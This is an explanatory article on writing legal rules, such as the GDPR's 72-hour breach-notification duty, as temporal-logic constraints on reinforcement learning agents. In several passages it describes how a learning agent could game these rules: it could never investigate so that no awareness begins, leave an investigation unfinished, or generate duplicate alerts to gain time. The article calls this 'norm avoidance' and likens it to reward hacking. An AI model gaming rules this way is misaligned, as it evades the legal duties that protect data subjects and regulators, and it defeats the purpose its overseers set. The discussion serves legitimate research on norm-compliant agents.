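# Encoding legal rules about deadlines, sequence, causation and intent as constraints on reinforcement learning agents

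## What does it mean to hold a learning agent to a legal rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Developers want to use such agents where the law already applies, such as on roads, in warehouses and on company networks.

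Some legal rules are easy to impose on a learning agent. If the law forbids an act outright, an engineer can remove it from the agent's available actions. Many other rules are harder to impose because whether someone has broken them depends on when an act took place, what came before it, whether it caused harm, or the purpose behind it. Researchers in logic, computer science and law have looked for ways to write such rules precisely, build them into an agent's training or operation, and check the result.

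### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a software agent might handle a company's security incidents, making one decision every hour. Each state records which servers are running, which alerts are open and whether anybody has written to the regulator. The actions might be to investigate, isolate a server, restore a service, send a notification or wait. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state and a reward, such as plus 1 for each hour in which customers can log in. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

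In that total, later rewards usually count for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and Rₜ is the reward t steps from now, the value of a policy π in state s is

V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over chance. Discounting matters for deadlines. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that falls 72 hours from now weighs about 48 today. With γ = 0.95 it weighs about 2.5. If a timely report requires work that starts on the first day, the second setting gives the agent almost no numerical reason to start.

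The labelling function gives the model its legal meaning by determining which legally relevant facts hold. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), a paper on training agents to respect norms, defines it as a map from each state-action pair to a set of basic statements, such as "breach discovered" or "notification sent". A trace is the hour-by-hour record of these facts and the agent's actions over one run.

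Whether the labels cover actions as well as states affects which breaches a program detects. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni give two driving examples in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A program that checks only state labels classes waiting at a red light as a breach of the duty to stop, because the state alone does not show that the driver stops. It also misses a driver who takes a drink at the wheel, because "driving" is a lawful state and the offence is the act of drinking.

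### Duties, permissions and what counts as what

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, provides the vocabulary for stating the rules. An obligation O(α) means that α ought to be the case, and a prohibition of α is written O(¬α). Most legal duties are conditional, and logicians write O(α|β) for "α is obligatory when β". A permission usually works as an exception to an obligation or prohibition, and nobody can violate it. For example, a company that is permitted to stay silent breaks no rule by reporting.

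Obligations, prohibitions and permissions regulate conduct, while constitutive rules determine what counts as what in law, in the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A log may show that an unknown address downloaded 40,000 customer records, which is a brute fact. Calling the download a "personal data breach" is a legal classification, as is treating a form submitted through the regulator's website as a "notification". Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-compliant agents, describes an earlier design in which the environment returns labels for each state and constitutive norms then determine from those labels whether the agent committed a violation. An error in classification carries into the later steps, however carefully the designer has written the duty.

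### One article of data protection law

The company in the example is subject to the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 33 covers personal data breaches and binds the "controller", the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must notify the national data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, if feasible, "not later than 72 hours after having become aware of it" (GDPR.eu, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). The article's first paragraph alone contains four components.

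| Component of Article 33(1) | Kind of rule | Translation for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller becomes aware of a breach | Trigger of a conditional duty | The label "aware" becomes true and a clock starts |
| Notify within 72 hours | Obligation with a deadline | "Notified" must appear within 72 hourly steps |
| Risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely | Exception, in effect a permission not to notify | "Risk unlikely" lifts the duty |
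| A later notification must include reasons for the delay | Duty that follows lateness | "Notified" after step 72 requires "reasons given" |

The table simplifies the law. The 72 hours apply only "where feasible", so a late notification is not always a breach. A company must give reasons whenever it notifies late, but this duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation (one that arises because another duty has been breached) only if the company could have met the deadline. "Undue delay" has no fixed length, so a company that has everything ready after five hours but waits until hour 71 may well have broken the rule.

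The clock starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, but Article 33 does not spell out whether that happens when its software flags an anomaly or only when an employee reads the alert. A learning agent penalised for late notification could exploit this ambiguity. Instead of notifying in time, it could avoid the penalty by never investigating, so that the company never becomes "aware". Alcaraz calls such gaming of norms "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not want.

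According to Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, later paragraphs of the article allow a controller that lacks some of the required information to supply it in phases. An incomplete investigation therefore does not excuse a failure to notify. The controller must also document every breach in enough detail for the authority to verify compliance. The risk exception does not cover this duty, so an agent that correctly decides not to notify must still leave a record, which is close to what computer scientists call a trace.

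The 72-hour deadline still applies but may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to result in a high risk (Mondaq, *Europe's Digital Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Council's text includes both changes and stresses that they are not yet law. As of 24 November 2026, negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament's position (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

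Changing the deadline from 72 to 96 hours is trivial in a formal encoding, but changing the risk threshold is not. Under the present text, a company must notify unless the risk is low, so it has to notify when it cannot assess the risk. Under the proposal, it would have to notify only once a high risk is likely, so an agent with no risk label would not notify.

### Why the present state is not enough

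Suppose a breach is on file, all servers run normally, and nobody has notified the authority. Several histories could have led to this state. Perhaps the company became aware of the breach 10 hours ago and has 62 hours left to notify. Perhaps it became aware 80 hours ago, so the notification is late and must include reasons for the delay. Or perhaps it assessed the breach on the first day, found a risk unlikely, and does not have to notify the authority. The state description is the same in all three cases. Since a policy assigns one action to each state, the agent will act the same way in all of them, and further training cannot change that. Likewise, a reward function of the present state and action cannot penalise lateness if neither contains any sign of it.

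The obvious fix is to add the missing history to the state, for instance as a clock that starts at awareness of a breach. This works, and it can be done systematically. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe earlier work that attached rewards to partial traces instead of single state-action pairs, then converted the result into an equivalent, larger MDP. However, a clock with values from 0 to 72 can multiply the number of states by 73, and separate clocks for two simultaneous breaches can multiply it by 5,329. An agent that learns by trial and error needs experience across these states, so designers have good reason to store only the history the rule requires, which they can specify exactly with temporal formulas.

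A rule that reaches beyond the present step can depend on the order of events as well as on elapsed time. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council's Digital Omnibus text would allow trade secrets to be disclosed only after the data holder and the user had adopted all necessary confidentiality measures. Disclosing them first would be unlawful even if both steps happened on the same afternoon.

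Causation is harder. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage they suffer as a result of an infringement. Suppose the company notifies the authority a week late and a customer loses money to fraud in the meantime. Her claim depends on whether she would have kept the money if the company had acted in time. We can't determine that from a record of what happened without some model of what would have happened otherwise.

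Rules about intent add a further difficulty. Lewis Silkin reports that under the Council's text, a company could treat a person's requests for their own data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Two people could send the same twenty letters on the same dates, one out of worry and the other out of spite, and have different legal positions despite identical traces. A larger state can therefore handle time and order, provided the labels are right, but causation and intent require information that a trace does not contain.

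### Whose duty is it?

Article 33 makes the controller, not its software, responsible for the notification, whether an employee, a contractor or a trained policy handles the incident. An outside firm that processes the data on the controller's behalf has its own duty to inform the controller without undue delay. The sanctions fall on the same parties. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, puts the maximum fine for failing to notify at EUR 10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Under current law, holding the agent to the rule therefore means that the company shapes the agent's behaviour so that the company itself complies.

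O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that the law should impose a broad array of duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that rigorously satisfy them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law. If a manager told the incident agent to hold back a notification until after the quarterly results, it would refuse. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically evaluates the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and identifies its central innovation as imposing legal duties on agents without granting them the full rights of legal persons.

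The case for the proposal rests largely on the weakness of the alternative. Holding developers, deployers or users liable gives them a reason to keep their agents lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues do not reject this approach, but they point out that liability protects poorly where immunity doctrines shield officials and the state. Sanctions against the agents themselves may not fill the gap either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents' motivations may differ so much from those of people and companies that it is unclear whether the threat of a sanction would deter them.

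O'Keefe and colleagues are also sceptical of the method behind most research on formal rules. They write that older scholarship imagined legal compliance as hard-coding a small, fixed set of formal rules, whereas today's frontier systems can already reason about statutes in ordinary language with some reliability. The criticism is fair for terms like "undue delay", but formal rules permit proofs. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show that, as long as the norms do not conflict, a single policy can minimise the discounted count of violations of every norm. There is no comparable guarantee for an agent that can read Article 33, although the proof covers only the norms that somebody has written down and the facts that are labelled correctly.

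One objection to imposing legal duties on agents is that many areas of law rely on concepts such as intent and mens rea, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require, which do not carry over to AI systems in any straightforward way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to the aim, makes this point and suggests that the law itself may need amendment. The objection is strong for fraud or murder and much weaker for a reporting deadline, which a company can miss without intending anything. It still applies in part to Article 33, because being "aware" is also a state of mind. Courts routinely attribute employees' knowledge to their company. Before the 72 hours can begin to run, somebody has to decide, through a constitutive rule, whether an unread alert in a software agent's memory is knowledge in the same sense.

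## How are deadlines and required sequences written as formulas?

To store only the history a rule requires, designers must state exactly which past facts matter. They usually do this in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), whose formulas are true or false of a whole run. Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify concurrent programs, which may run forever. LTLf uses the same symbols but applies them to runs that end, as an agent's training runs do.

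### The operators on a five-step trace

LTLf takes labels such as "notified", joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that look ahead along the trace. Here is a five-hour run of the incident agent, with an artificially short deadline:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | aware, investigating | investigating | investigating | notified | deadline |

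Each label applies only to the hour in which it appears, so "notified" is true in the hour the notification goes out and false afterwards. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi treat "next" and "until" as basic and define "eventually", "always" and "release" from them.

| Operator | When it is true | Example at step 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
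| Next, ○φ | There is a next step and φ holds there | ○investigating | True |
| Eventually, ◇φ | φ holds now or at a later step | ◇notified | True, because of step 3 |
| Always, □φ | φ holds from now to the last step | □investigating | False, because of step 3 |
| Until, φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | investigating U notified | True |
| Release, φ R ψ | ψ holds up to and including the first step where φ holds, or to the end if φ never does | notified R ¬deadline | True |

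Release is the least intuitive of the five. It is shorthand for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), so the release formula in the last row is true if "¬notified U deadline" is false. That until-formula is false because the notification comes at step 3, before the deadline at step 4.

Formulas can behave unexpectedly at the end of a trace. At step 4, ○φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. Where that is too strict, designers use a "weak next", ●φ, which is true at the last step whatever φ is. De Giacomo and Vardi also show that □◇φ, which requires φ to keep recurring over an infinite run, only requires φ at the last step of a finite run. If a designer wrote □◇backup to demand regular backups, a year-long run with a single backup in its final hour would satisfy the formula.

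Specialists make such mistakes too. DECLARE, a framework for describing business processes with temporal rules, has a standard pattern that is supposed to stop task *b* from coming directly after task *a*. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found that the published formula also prevents a run from ending with *a*, which the informal descriptions of the pattern had missed. They also give a set of rules that only an infinite run can satisfy: *a* happens at some point, every *a* needs a later *b*, every *b* needs a later *a*, and the two never happen at the same time. Two parties who must each answer the other's latest letter have the same problem, because one of them will owe a reply whenever the correspondence stops.

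### Three types of duty

LTLf formulas can describe what happens but not what *ought* to happen. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore represents duties indirectly, using two kinds of formula. A compliance specification is true of exactly the traces that do not breach the rule, and a violation specification becomes true when a breach occurs. In the table, β is the trigger, α is what the duty requires and δ is the deadline.

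| Obligation | What it requires | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | α at every step where β holds | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | From β onwards, α at every step until δ | □(β → (δ R α)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | After β, α at least once before δ | □(β → (α R ¬δ)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

A duty to isolate a server in any hour when malware is active on it is a punctual obligation. A duty to preserve the logs from the discovery of a breach until the investigation closes is a maintenance obligation, and the duty to notify the authority under Article 33 is an achievement obligation. Neufeld and colleagues tested an achievement obligation in a simple game where a merchant gathers goods and must reach the market before sundown. After training with a penalty attached to the violation formula, the agent took a shorter, less profitable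 route and arrived in time.

Each violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification beside it. For the achievement obligation the derivation goes as follows:

1. Start with ¬□(β → (α R ¬δ)). A condition that does not always hold must fail at some step, so this equals ◇¬(β → (α R ¬δ)).
2. An "if … then" statement fails only when its first part is true and its second part false, which gives ◇(β ∧ ¬(α R ¬δ)).
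3. By the definition of release, ¬(α R ¬δ) is the same as ¬α U δ, which gives ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)).

In words, the trigger occurs at some step, and the deadline then arrives before the required act.

### At the deadline, and before it

Suppose the company sends the notification in the same step that carries the deadline label. The formula ¬α U δ requires α to be false at every step before δ, but not at δ itself, so the formula is true and the notification counts as late. The maintenance formula δ R α requires α to be true up to and including the deadline step, so deleting the logs in the deadline hour is a breach. If both duties use the same deadline label, the company must notify before the final hour but still preserve its logs during it.

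Article 33 allows notification up to and including hour 72. The designer can either put the deadline label on step 73 or change the violation specification to ◇(β ∧ (¬α U (δ ∧ ¬α))), which is true only if the act has still not occurred at the deadline step.

A run may also end before the deadline. If the trace stops at hour 50 without a notification, δ never occurs and the violation specification is false. This is legally correct, since nobody is late at hour 50, but if every training run lasts 48 hours, the agent never receives the penalty, however often it ignores the duty. The designer could instead require β → (¬δ U α), which is true only if α occurs. However, that formula also reports a breach when the company discovers an incident one hour before the run ends and has not yet sent the notification. It is usually better to let each run continue until no duty is open.

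### "B only after A"

The Council's text on trade secrets allows disclosure only after the parties have adopted confidentiality measures. DECLARE has a pattern for such ordering rules called "precedence", written ¬b W a, where a is the adoption of the measures, b is disclosure and W means "weak until". Disclosure must not happen until the measures are adopted, and if they never are, it must not happen at all. A run in which nobody discloses anything therefore complies.

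The pattern also accepts a run in which a and b first happen in the same step. DECLARE assumes that only one task happens at a time, so the problem does not arise there, but two things can easily happen within the same hour. A stricter formula is

measures R ¬disclosed,

which rules out disclosure up to and including the hour in which the parties adopt the measures. Its negation, ¬measures U disclosed, has the same shape as the core of the achievement violation, ¬α U δ. A rule about order is thus an achievement obligation with an event as its deadline: the parties must adopt the measures before the disclosure.

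Under either formula, adopting the measures once permits every later disclosure. If each disclosure needs fresh measures, the designer can use another DECLARE pattern, "alternate precedence", which requires a new a before every b. LTLf cannot express some rules about order and timing. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi show that it cannot express that something happens at an even-numbered step. A rule about alternate days might need this, unless the labels already mark those days. Their richer language, LDLf, can express such patterns, and reasoning in it is in the same complexity class as reasoning in LTLf.

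To apply a formula while the agent acts, a program translates it into an automaton, a finite-state device that reads the trace step by step and keeps track of the past events that matter to the rule. The automaton for ¬measures U disclosed has three states. It starts in "no measures yet". If it reads "disclosed", it moves to "violated". If it reads "measures" without "disclosed", it moves to "safe" and stays there. If it reads neither, it stays where it is. The violation specification is true of a trace exactly when the automaton finishes in "violated".

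### After the deadline

A formula that detects a missed deadline does not settle whether the act is still due afterwards. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, criticised earlier definitions of deadlines for leaving this open. They proposed classifying deadlines by whether they apply to an obligation or a permission, whether they concern achievement or maintenance, whether they carry an explicit sanction, and whether the duty persists after the deadline. Governatori and colleagues consider nine of the 16 possible combinations meaningful. A maintenance obligation, for example, cannot persist after its deadline, because the deadline is when it ends.

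| Type | Sanction | Persists | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement obligation | Yes | Yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days, or owe a fine as well |
| Achievement obligation | Yes | No | Deliver a wedding cake before the party, or risk losing the payment |
| Achievement obligation | No | Yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days |
| Achievement obligation | No | No | Arrive before dinner |
| Maintenance obligation | Yes | No | Keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account, or the bank blocks it |
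| Maintenance obligation | No | No | The same duty without the blocking |
| Achievement permission | No | No | Return a product within 30 days of delivery |
| Maintenance permission | Yes | No | Stay overdrawn for at most 30 consecutive days, then pay 10 percent interest |
| Maintenance permission | No | No | The same permission without the interest |

Governatori and colleagues use a logic with explicit time intervals, in which separate rules start an obligation, end it and register a violation. When a customer receives an invoice on day t, an obligation to pay begins, with no end date. Payment ends the obligation from the next day. If the obligation is still in force on day t + 31, the rules register a violation, but the customer still has to pay. By contrast, an obligation to deliver a wedding cake ends at the wedding, because the guests have no use for a late cake.

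Article 33 works like the invoice, since it provides for late notifications. In their training method, Neufeld and colleagues treat a missed achievement obligation more like the cake. After a violation, they return the automaton to its initial state so that it can detect further breaches. The agent receives the penalty at the deadline, and the automaton then no longer distinguishes a company with an overdue notification from one with no duty to notify. A designer who wants the agent to send the late notification has to write a separate rule for it.

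### Counting to 72

Sundown and disclosure are events that the environment supplies. A deadline can also be a score. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained agents in the arcade game Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. In all these cases the automaton only has to track whether the duty is open, but encoding Article 33 also requires a count of the hours.

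With one step per hour, a formula can count through repeated use of "next". If ○ᵏ stands for k nexts in a row, the violation specification is

◇(aware ∧ ¬notified ∧ ○¬notified ∧ ○²¬notified ∧ … ∧ ○⁷²¬notified).

It is true if the company becomes aware and no notification goes out in that step or any of the following 72. Negating it gives the compliance specification

□(aware → (notified ∨ ●notified ∨ ●²notified ∨ … ∨ ●⁷²notified)).

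The negation turns each next into a weak next. If a designer wrote the compliance specification directly and used the ordinary next, every run that ended early with an open duty would count as a breach.

The automaton for this rule needs an idle state, a waiting state for each number of silent steps from 1 to 72, and a "violated" state. No two waiting states can be merged. For example, if 10 and 11 silent steps shared a state, then after 62 more the automaton could not distinguish 72 silent steps, which comply with the rule, from 73, which breach it.

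If the automaton resets immediately after a violation, the agent must handle the other 73 states. Three such duties with independent clocks give 73³ = 389,017 combinations for every state of the original environment. Neufeld and colleagues note in the Pac-Man paper that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of norms. They train a neural network that takes the current state of each automaton as additional inputs, which avoids a table with one entry per combination. Three 72-hour counters would need 219 such inputs. The network still has to learn to act well across the combinations, but it can generalise from those it has seen to similar ones.

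Coarser time steps also reduce the number of combinations. With six-hour steps, each counter needs only 13 values and three counters have 2,197 combinations, but the agent may misjudge a deadline by several hours.

Translating a formula into an automaton can also take a lot of computation. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a translation that first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, and then makes it deterministic. Each stage can increase the size exponentially. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) obtains an exponential improvement for formulas about the past, such as "the company became aware 72 hours ago and has not notified since". The designer has to write the rule in this form from the start, because converting between past formulas and ordinary LTLf can also take a lot of computation.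 The gain is limited for the 72-hour rule, since the automaton has to distinguish the same 73 situations however the designer phrases it.

### Several incidents at once

Suppose the company discovers breach A at hour 0 and breach B at hour 40, and notifies the authority of A at hour 60. If both breaches use the same labels, the notification about A also counts as notification of B, because the formula only requires some notification after hour 40. A single clock that restarts at each discovery would wrongly move the deadline for A from hour 72 to hour 112. Each open incident therefore needs its own labels and counter, and the designer has to decide in advance how many incidents the agent can track.

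Sometimes a repeated trigger leaves the existing deadline in place or replaces it, instead of creating a separate duty. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, compare two ways of ordering people to leave a building within 10 minutes. If an alarm gives the order and keeps ringing, the deadline should not keep moving. They model this with a "blocking" relation, under which the first application of a norm prevents later ones from taking effect. If a person gives the order over a loudspeaker and repeats it two minutes later, the deadline arguably becomes two minutes later too. They model this with a "cancelling" relation, under which the later application replaces the earlier one.

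Three alerts about the same data breach should work like the alarm, or an agent could gain time by generating more alerts. Two different breaches need neither relation because both duties apply at the same time. The formula cannot determine whether two alerts concern the same breach, so the labelling function has to.

A label that stays true for too long can also create unintended duties. Suppose "aware" remains true in every hour after discovery, while "notified" is true only in the hour of sending. A company that notifies once, at hour 50, has a new duty at hour 51 and is in breach under the formula at hour 123.

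### Real time

Counting in steps involves rounding. If a company becomes aware of a breach at 09:10 on Monday and notifies at 09:50 on Thursday, it has taken 72 hours and 40 minutes. With hourly steps, the two events are 72 steps apart, so the notification counts as timely. A limit of 71 steps would prevent this error, but it would also count some notifications made within 72 hours as late.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) avoids the rounding by attaching time intervals to the operators and evaluating formulas on traces with timestamps. The 72-hour duty becomes

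□(aware → ◇[0,72h] notified).

This formula is much shorter than the chain of next operators, and its meaning does not depend on the length of a step. A program that checks it still needs a clock, which has the same 73 values as before if time advances in whole hours.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same idea to quantities that vary continuously. A service contract might require a website's response time to stay below 200 milliseconds for an hour. STL can express this requirement and also measure the margin by which a run meets or misses it. A run that peaks at 180 milliseconds has a margin of 20, and one that peaks at 230 has a margin of minus 30. An agent can learn from a shrinking margin before it breaks the rule. The margin is useful for speeds and distances but less useful for a notification, which has either gone out or not.

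MTL and STL have no operators for duties or permissions. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, 2021) attaches time intervals to obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In the paper's example, a customer must collect a delivery at home between day 3 and day 5. If the customer misses the delivery, the courier leaves a notice and the customer must collect the goods from the post station within 7 days. The customer may then return the goods within 30 days. The logic has one operator for clauses that follow in sequence and another for a fallback duty that applies after a breach.

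The interval for returning the goods starts when the customer collects them, so someone who collects on day 3 can return them until day 33. A return on day 37 breaches no duty in this logic, but it doesn't exercise the right to return either. A violation specification cannot record the difference between a return on time and a late one, because nobody can violate a permission. The logic is still a first proposal. Time advances in whole units, two actions cannot happen in the same step, and Kharraz and colleagues leave an algorithm for detecting contradictory clauses to later work.

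### Periods that need interpretation

A deadline can be ambiguous even when it specifies a number of days. In *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) encoded a contract for a yacht berth that gave the renter 10 weekdays to pay after receiving the invoice. If the invoice is received at time t, their rule registers a violation at t + 11, which is correct if every step is a weekday. But the same encoding gives the rental season in calendar dates. If each step is a calendar day, a renter who received the invoice on a Monday would be reported in breach on the Friday of the following week, although payment would not be due until the Monday after that. They also found that some clauses, such as the one that renews the contract unless a party withdraws, can be encoded in several ways with different legal meanings.

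"Without undue delay" in Article 33 is harder to encode. The label "undue" can replace the deadline label, as in "notified R ¬undue", but someone has to decide in which hour "undue" becomes true.

The designer could choose a fixed limit, such as 24 hours. Idle waiting would then be allowed up to that hour, and a company with good reasons for needing 40 hours would be in breach. The legal standard lets an authority weigh those reasons afterwards, but a fixed limit excludes them. A fixed limit also gives a learning agent an incentive to wait. If notifying reduces the agent's reward, for example by taking an hour away from restoring servers, discounting makes the same penalty smaller when it comes later. Unless waiting also reduces the reward, the best policy is to notify in the last hour that the formula allows.

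Tying the deadline to an event comes closer to the purpose of the rule. For instance, the agent could have to notify within two hours of having the required facts:

□(ready → ◇[0,2h] notified).

This separates necessary investigation from idle waiting. However, the agent could delay the duty by leaving the investigation unfinished, much as it could avoid becoming "aware" by never investigating. The 72-hour limit must therefore apply alongside the shorter one.

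## Why do exceptions and breaches resist translation into temporal logic?

Temporal logic has no symbol for "obligatory" or "permitted". This hardly matters for a single duty with a trigger and a deadline. It matters more when one rule depends on another, for example when the law permits an act only if it also permits a second act, or imposes a new duty because somebody has breached an old one. Researchers disagree about whether temporal logic can represent such rules at all.

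### A fictional privacy act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tested the idea on an invented privacy act based on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

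Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, which the act defines as separate categories. It then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the illegal collection of personal information, but the company was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal too. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

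He then translated the act into temporal logic. If A stands for collecting personal information, □¬A seems a natural way to write "A is forbidden". A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬□¬A, which is equivalent to ◇A.

A rule that starts from a breach can never apply if "A is forbidden and A happens" is translated as □¬A ∧ A, because that formula is a contradiction. Governatori avoids this with an operator, ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same step or later. In the table, B is destroying the personal information, C is having a court order and D is collecting medical information.

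| Formula | Intended meaning | Value for the company's run |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, A is forbidden, and B makes up for a breach | True, because the company destroys the information |
| C → ◇A | With a court order, A is permitted | True, because there is no court order |
| □¬A → □¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D | True, because the company does collect personal information |
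| ◇A → ◇D | If A is permitted, so is D | True, because the company collects both kinds |

All four formulas are true, so the run counts as lawful, a result the lawyers rejected. The mistake is in the third row, where □¬A is meant to express that collecting personal information is forbidden but is true only if nobody ever collects any. Once the company breaks that prohibition, □¬A is false and the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies. If the company had collected only medical information, the third row's formula would have been false and the breach detected. The second row has the opposite fault, because C → ◇A is false when a company obtains a court order and never uses it, even though the order only permitted collection.

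In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) made a similar case against software that uses temporal logic to check business processes. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) had already criticised two such tools, MoBuCom and Compass, because they mostly check whether tasks happen in the right order and miss violations and their compensation. That paper presents a competing tool, Regorous, so its criticism is not impartial.

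### Why no formula can do both jobs

Governatori conceded that his example shows the failure of only one translation. Neufeld and colleagues, in their work on safe reinforcement learning, proved a more general result. Suppose a temporal formula O(α, β) is to meet two requirements. It must state that α is obligatory when β, so that its negation states that α is not obligatory when β. Truth must also match compliance, so that the formula for a norm is true of exactly the traces that comply with the norm. The proof shows that these requirements conflict:

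1. Take an obligation that at least one trace, σ, complies with. Since truth matches compliance, O(α, β) is true of σ.
2. The negation, ¬O(α, β), states that α is not obligatory when β. This is a permission to leave α undone.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so σ complies with this one as well. Therefore ¬O(α, β) is also true of σ.
4. A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same trace, so no such formula exists.

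The proof does not depend on any temporal operator, so a more expressive language with ordinary negation, such as LDLf, would face the same problem. However, the proof assumes that truth matches compliance for both obligations and permissions, and a designer does not have to require both. A compliance specification such as □(β → α) is true of the right traces but does not state the duty. Its negation, ◇(β ∧ ¬α), means that a breach occurs, not that α is optional.

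### Describing lawful runs without stating the duty

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) gave essentially this reply to Governatori in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*. They argue that his example discredits only the reading of "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", which nobody should expect to work. They use ordinary temporal formulas, slightly simplified here, to divide all possible runs under the privacy act into three classes.

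| Class | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) | Nobody collects either kind of information without a court order |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D) | Someone illegally collects personal information but always destroys it later, and nobody illegally collects medical information |
| Violating | ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))) | Someone illegally collects medical information, or illegally collects personal information and never destroys it |

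The company's run is in the third class because it collected medical information without a court order, so the formulas give the same result as the lawyers. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction, since ◇B allows a company to wait for years.

Governatori anticipated this kind of answer. He accepted that someone could work out which runs are lawful and then write formulas to match, but he called this useless because people would already have done the legal reasoning. The objection has some force. The three formulas do not record that the permission to collect medical information depends on the permission to collect personal information. If the legislature amended Section 1 to allow collection with the person's consent, the permission in Section 3 would expand automatically, but the designer would have to notice the connection and replace C with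 "C or consent" throughout the formulas, including in the parts about medical information.

For training an agent, though, it is often enough to know which runs are unlawful, and the formulas identify those. Governatori's argument is strong against translating a statute clause by clause, with □ for "forbidden" and ◇ for "permitted", but much weaker against using temporal formulas to check behaviour after someone has worked out what the statute requires.

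### Late notification, with and without reasons

Even a correct compliance specification loses information when one duty arises from the breach of another. Suppose the company in the Article 33 example could have notified the authority in time. A designer might use "and" to join the company's duty to notify within 72 hours with its duty to give reasons if it notifies late.

| What the company does | Notify in time | If late, give reasons | Both |
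|---|---|---|---|
| Notifies at hour 60 | True | True | True |
| Notifies at hour 80 with reasons | False | True | False |
| Notifies at hour 80 without reasons | False | False | False |
| Never notifies | False | True | False |

The last column is false for every run except the first. An agent that has missed the deadline therefore gains nothing by giving reasons, at least if it is trained only on the combined formula.

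Neufeld and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a trace complies with the primary duty, the breach that would trigger the contrary-to-duty obligation never occurs, so adding that obligation to a specification that requires full compliance does not change which traces satisfy the specification.

The alternative is to require only weak compliance, which accepts the breach of a duty if the agent complies with the duty that the breach triggers. But Neufeld and colleagues also prove that the primary duty then usually makes no difference. Their example is the "gentle murder" puzzle from deontic logic, in which you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Under weak compliance, a gentle murder is as acceptable as no murder. They consider weak compliance suitable for the privacy act, where destroying the information makes up for collecting it, but not for the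 murder case.

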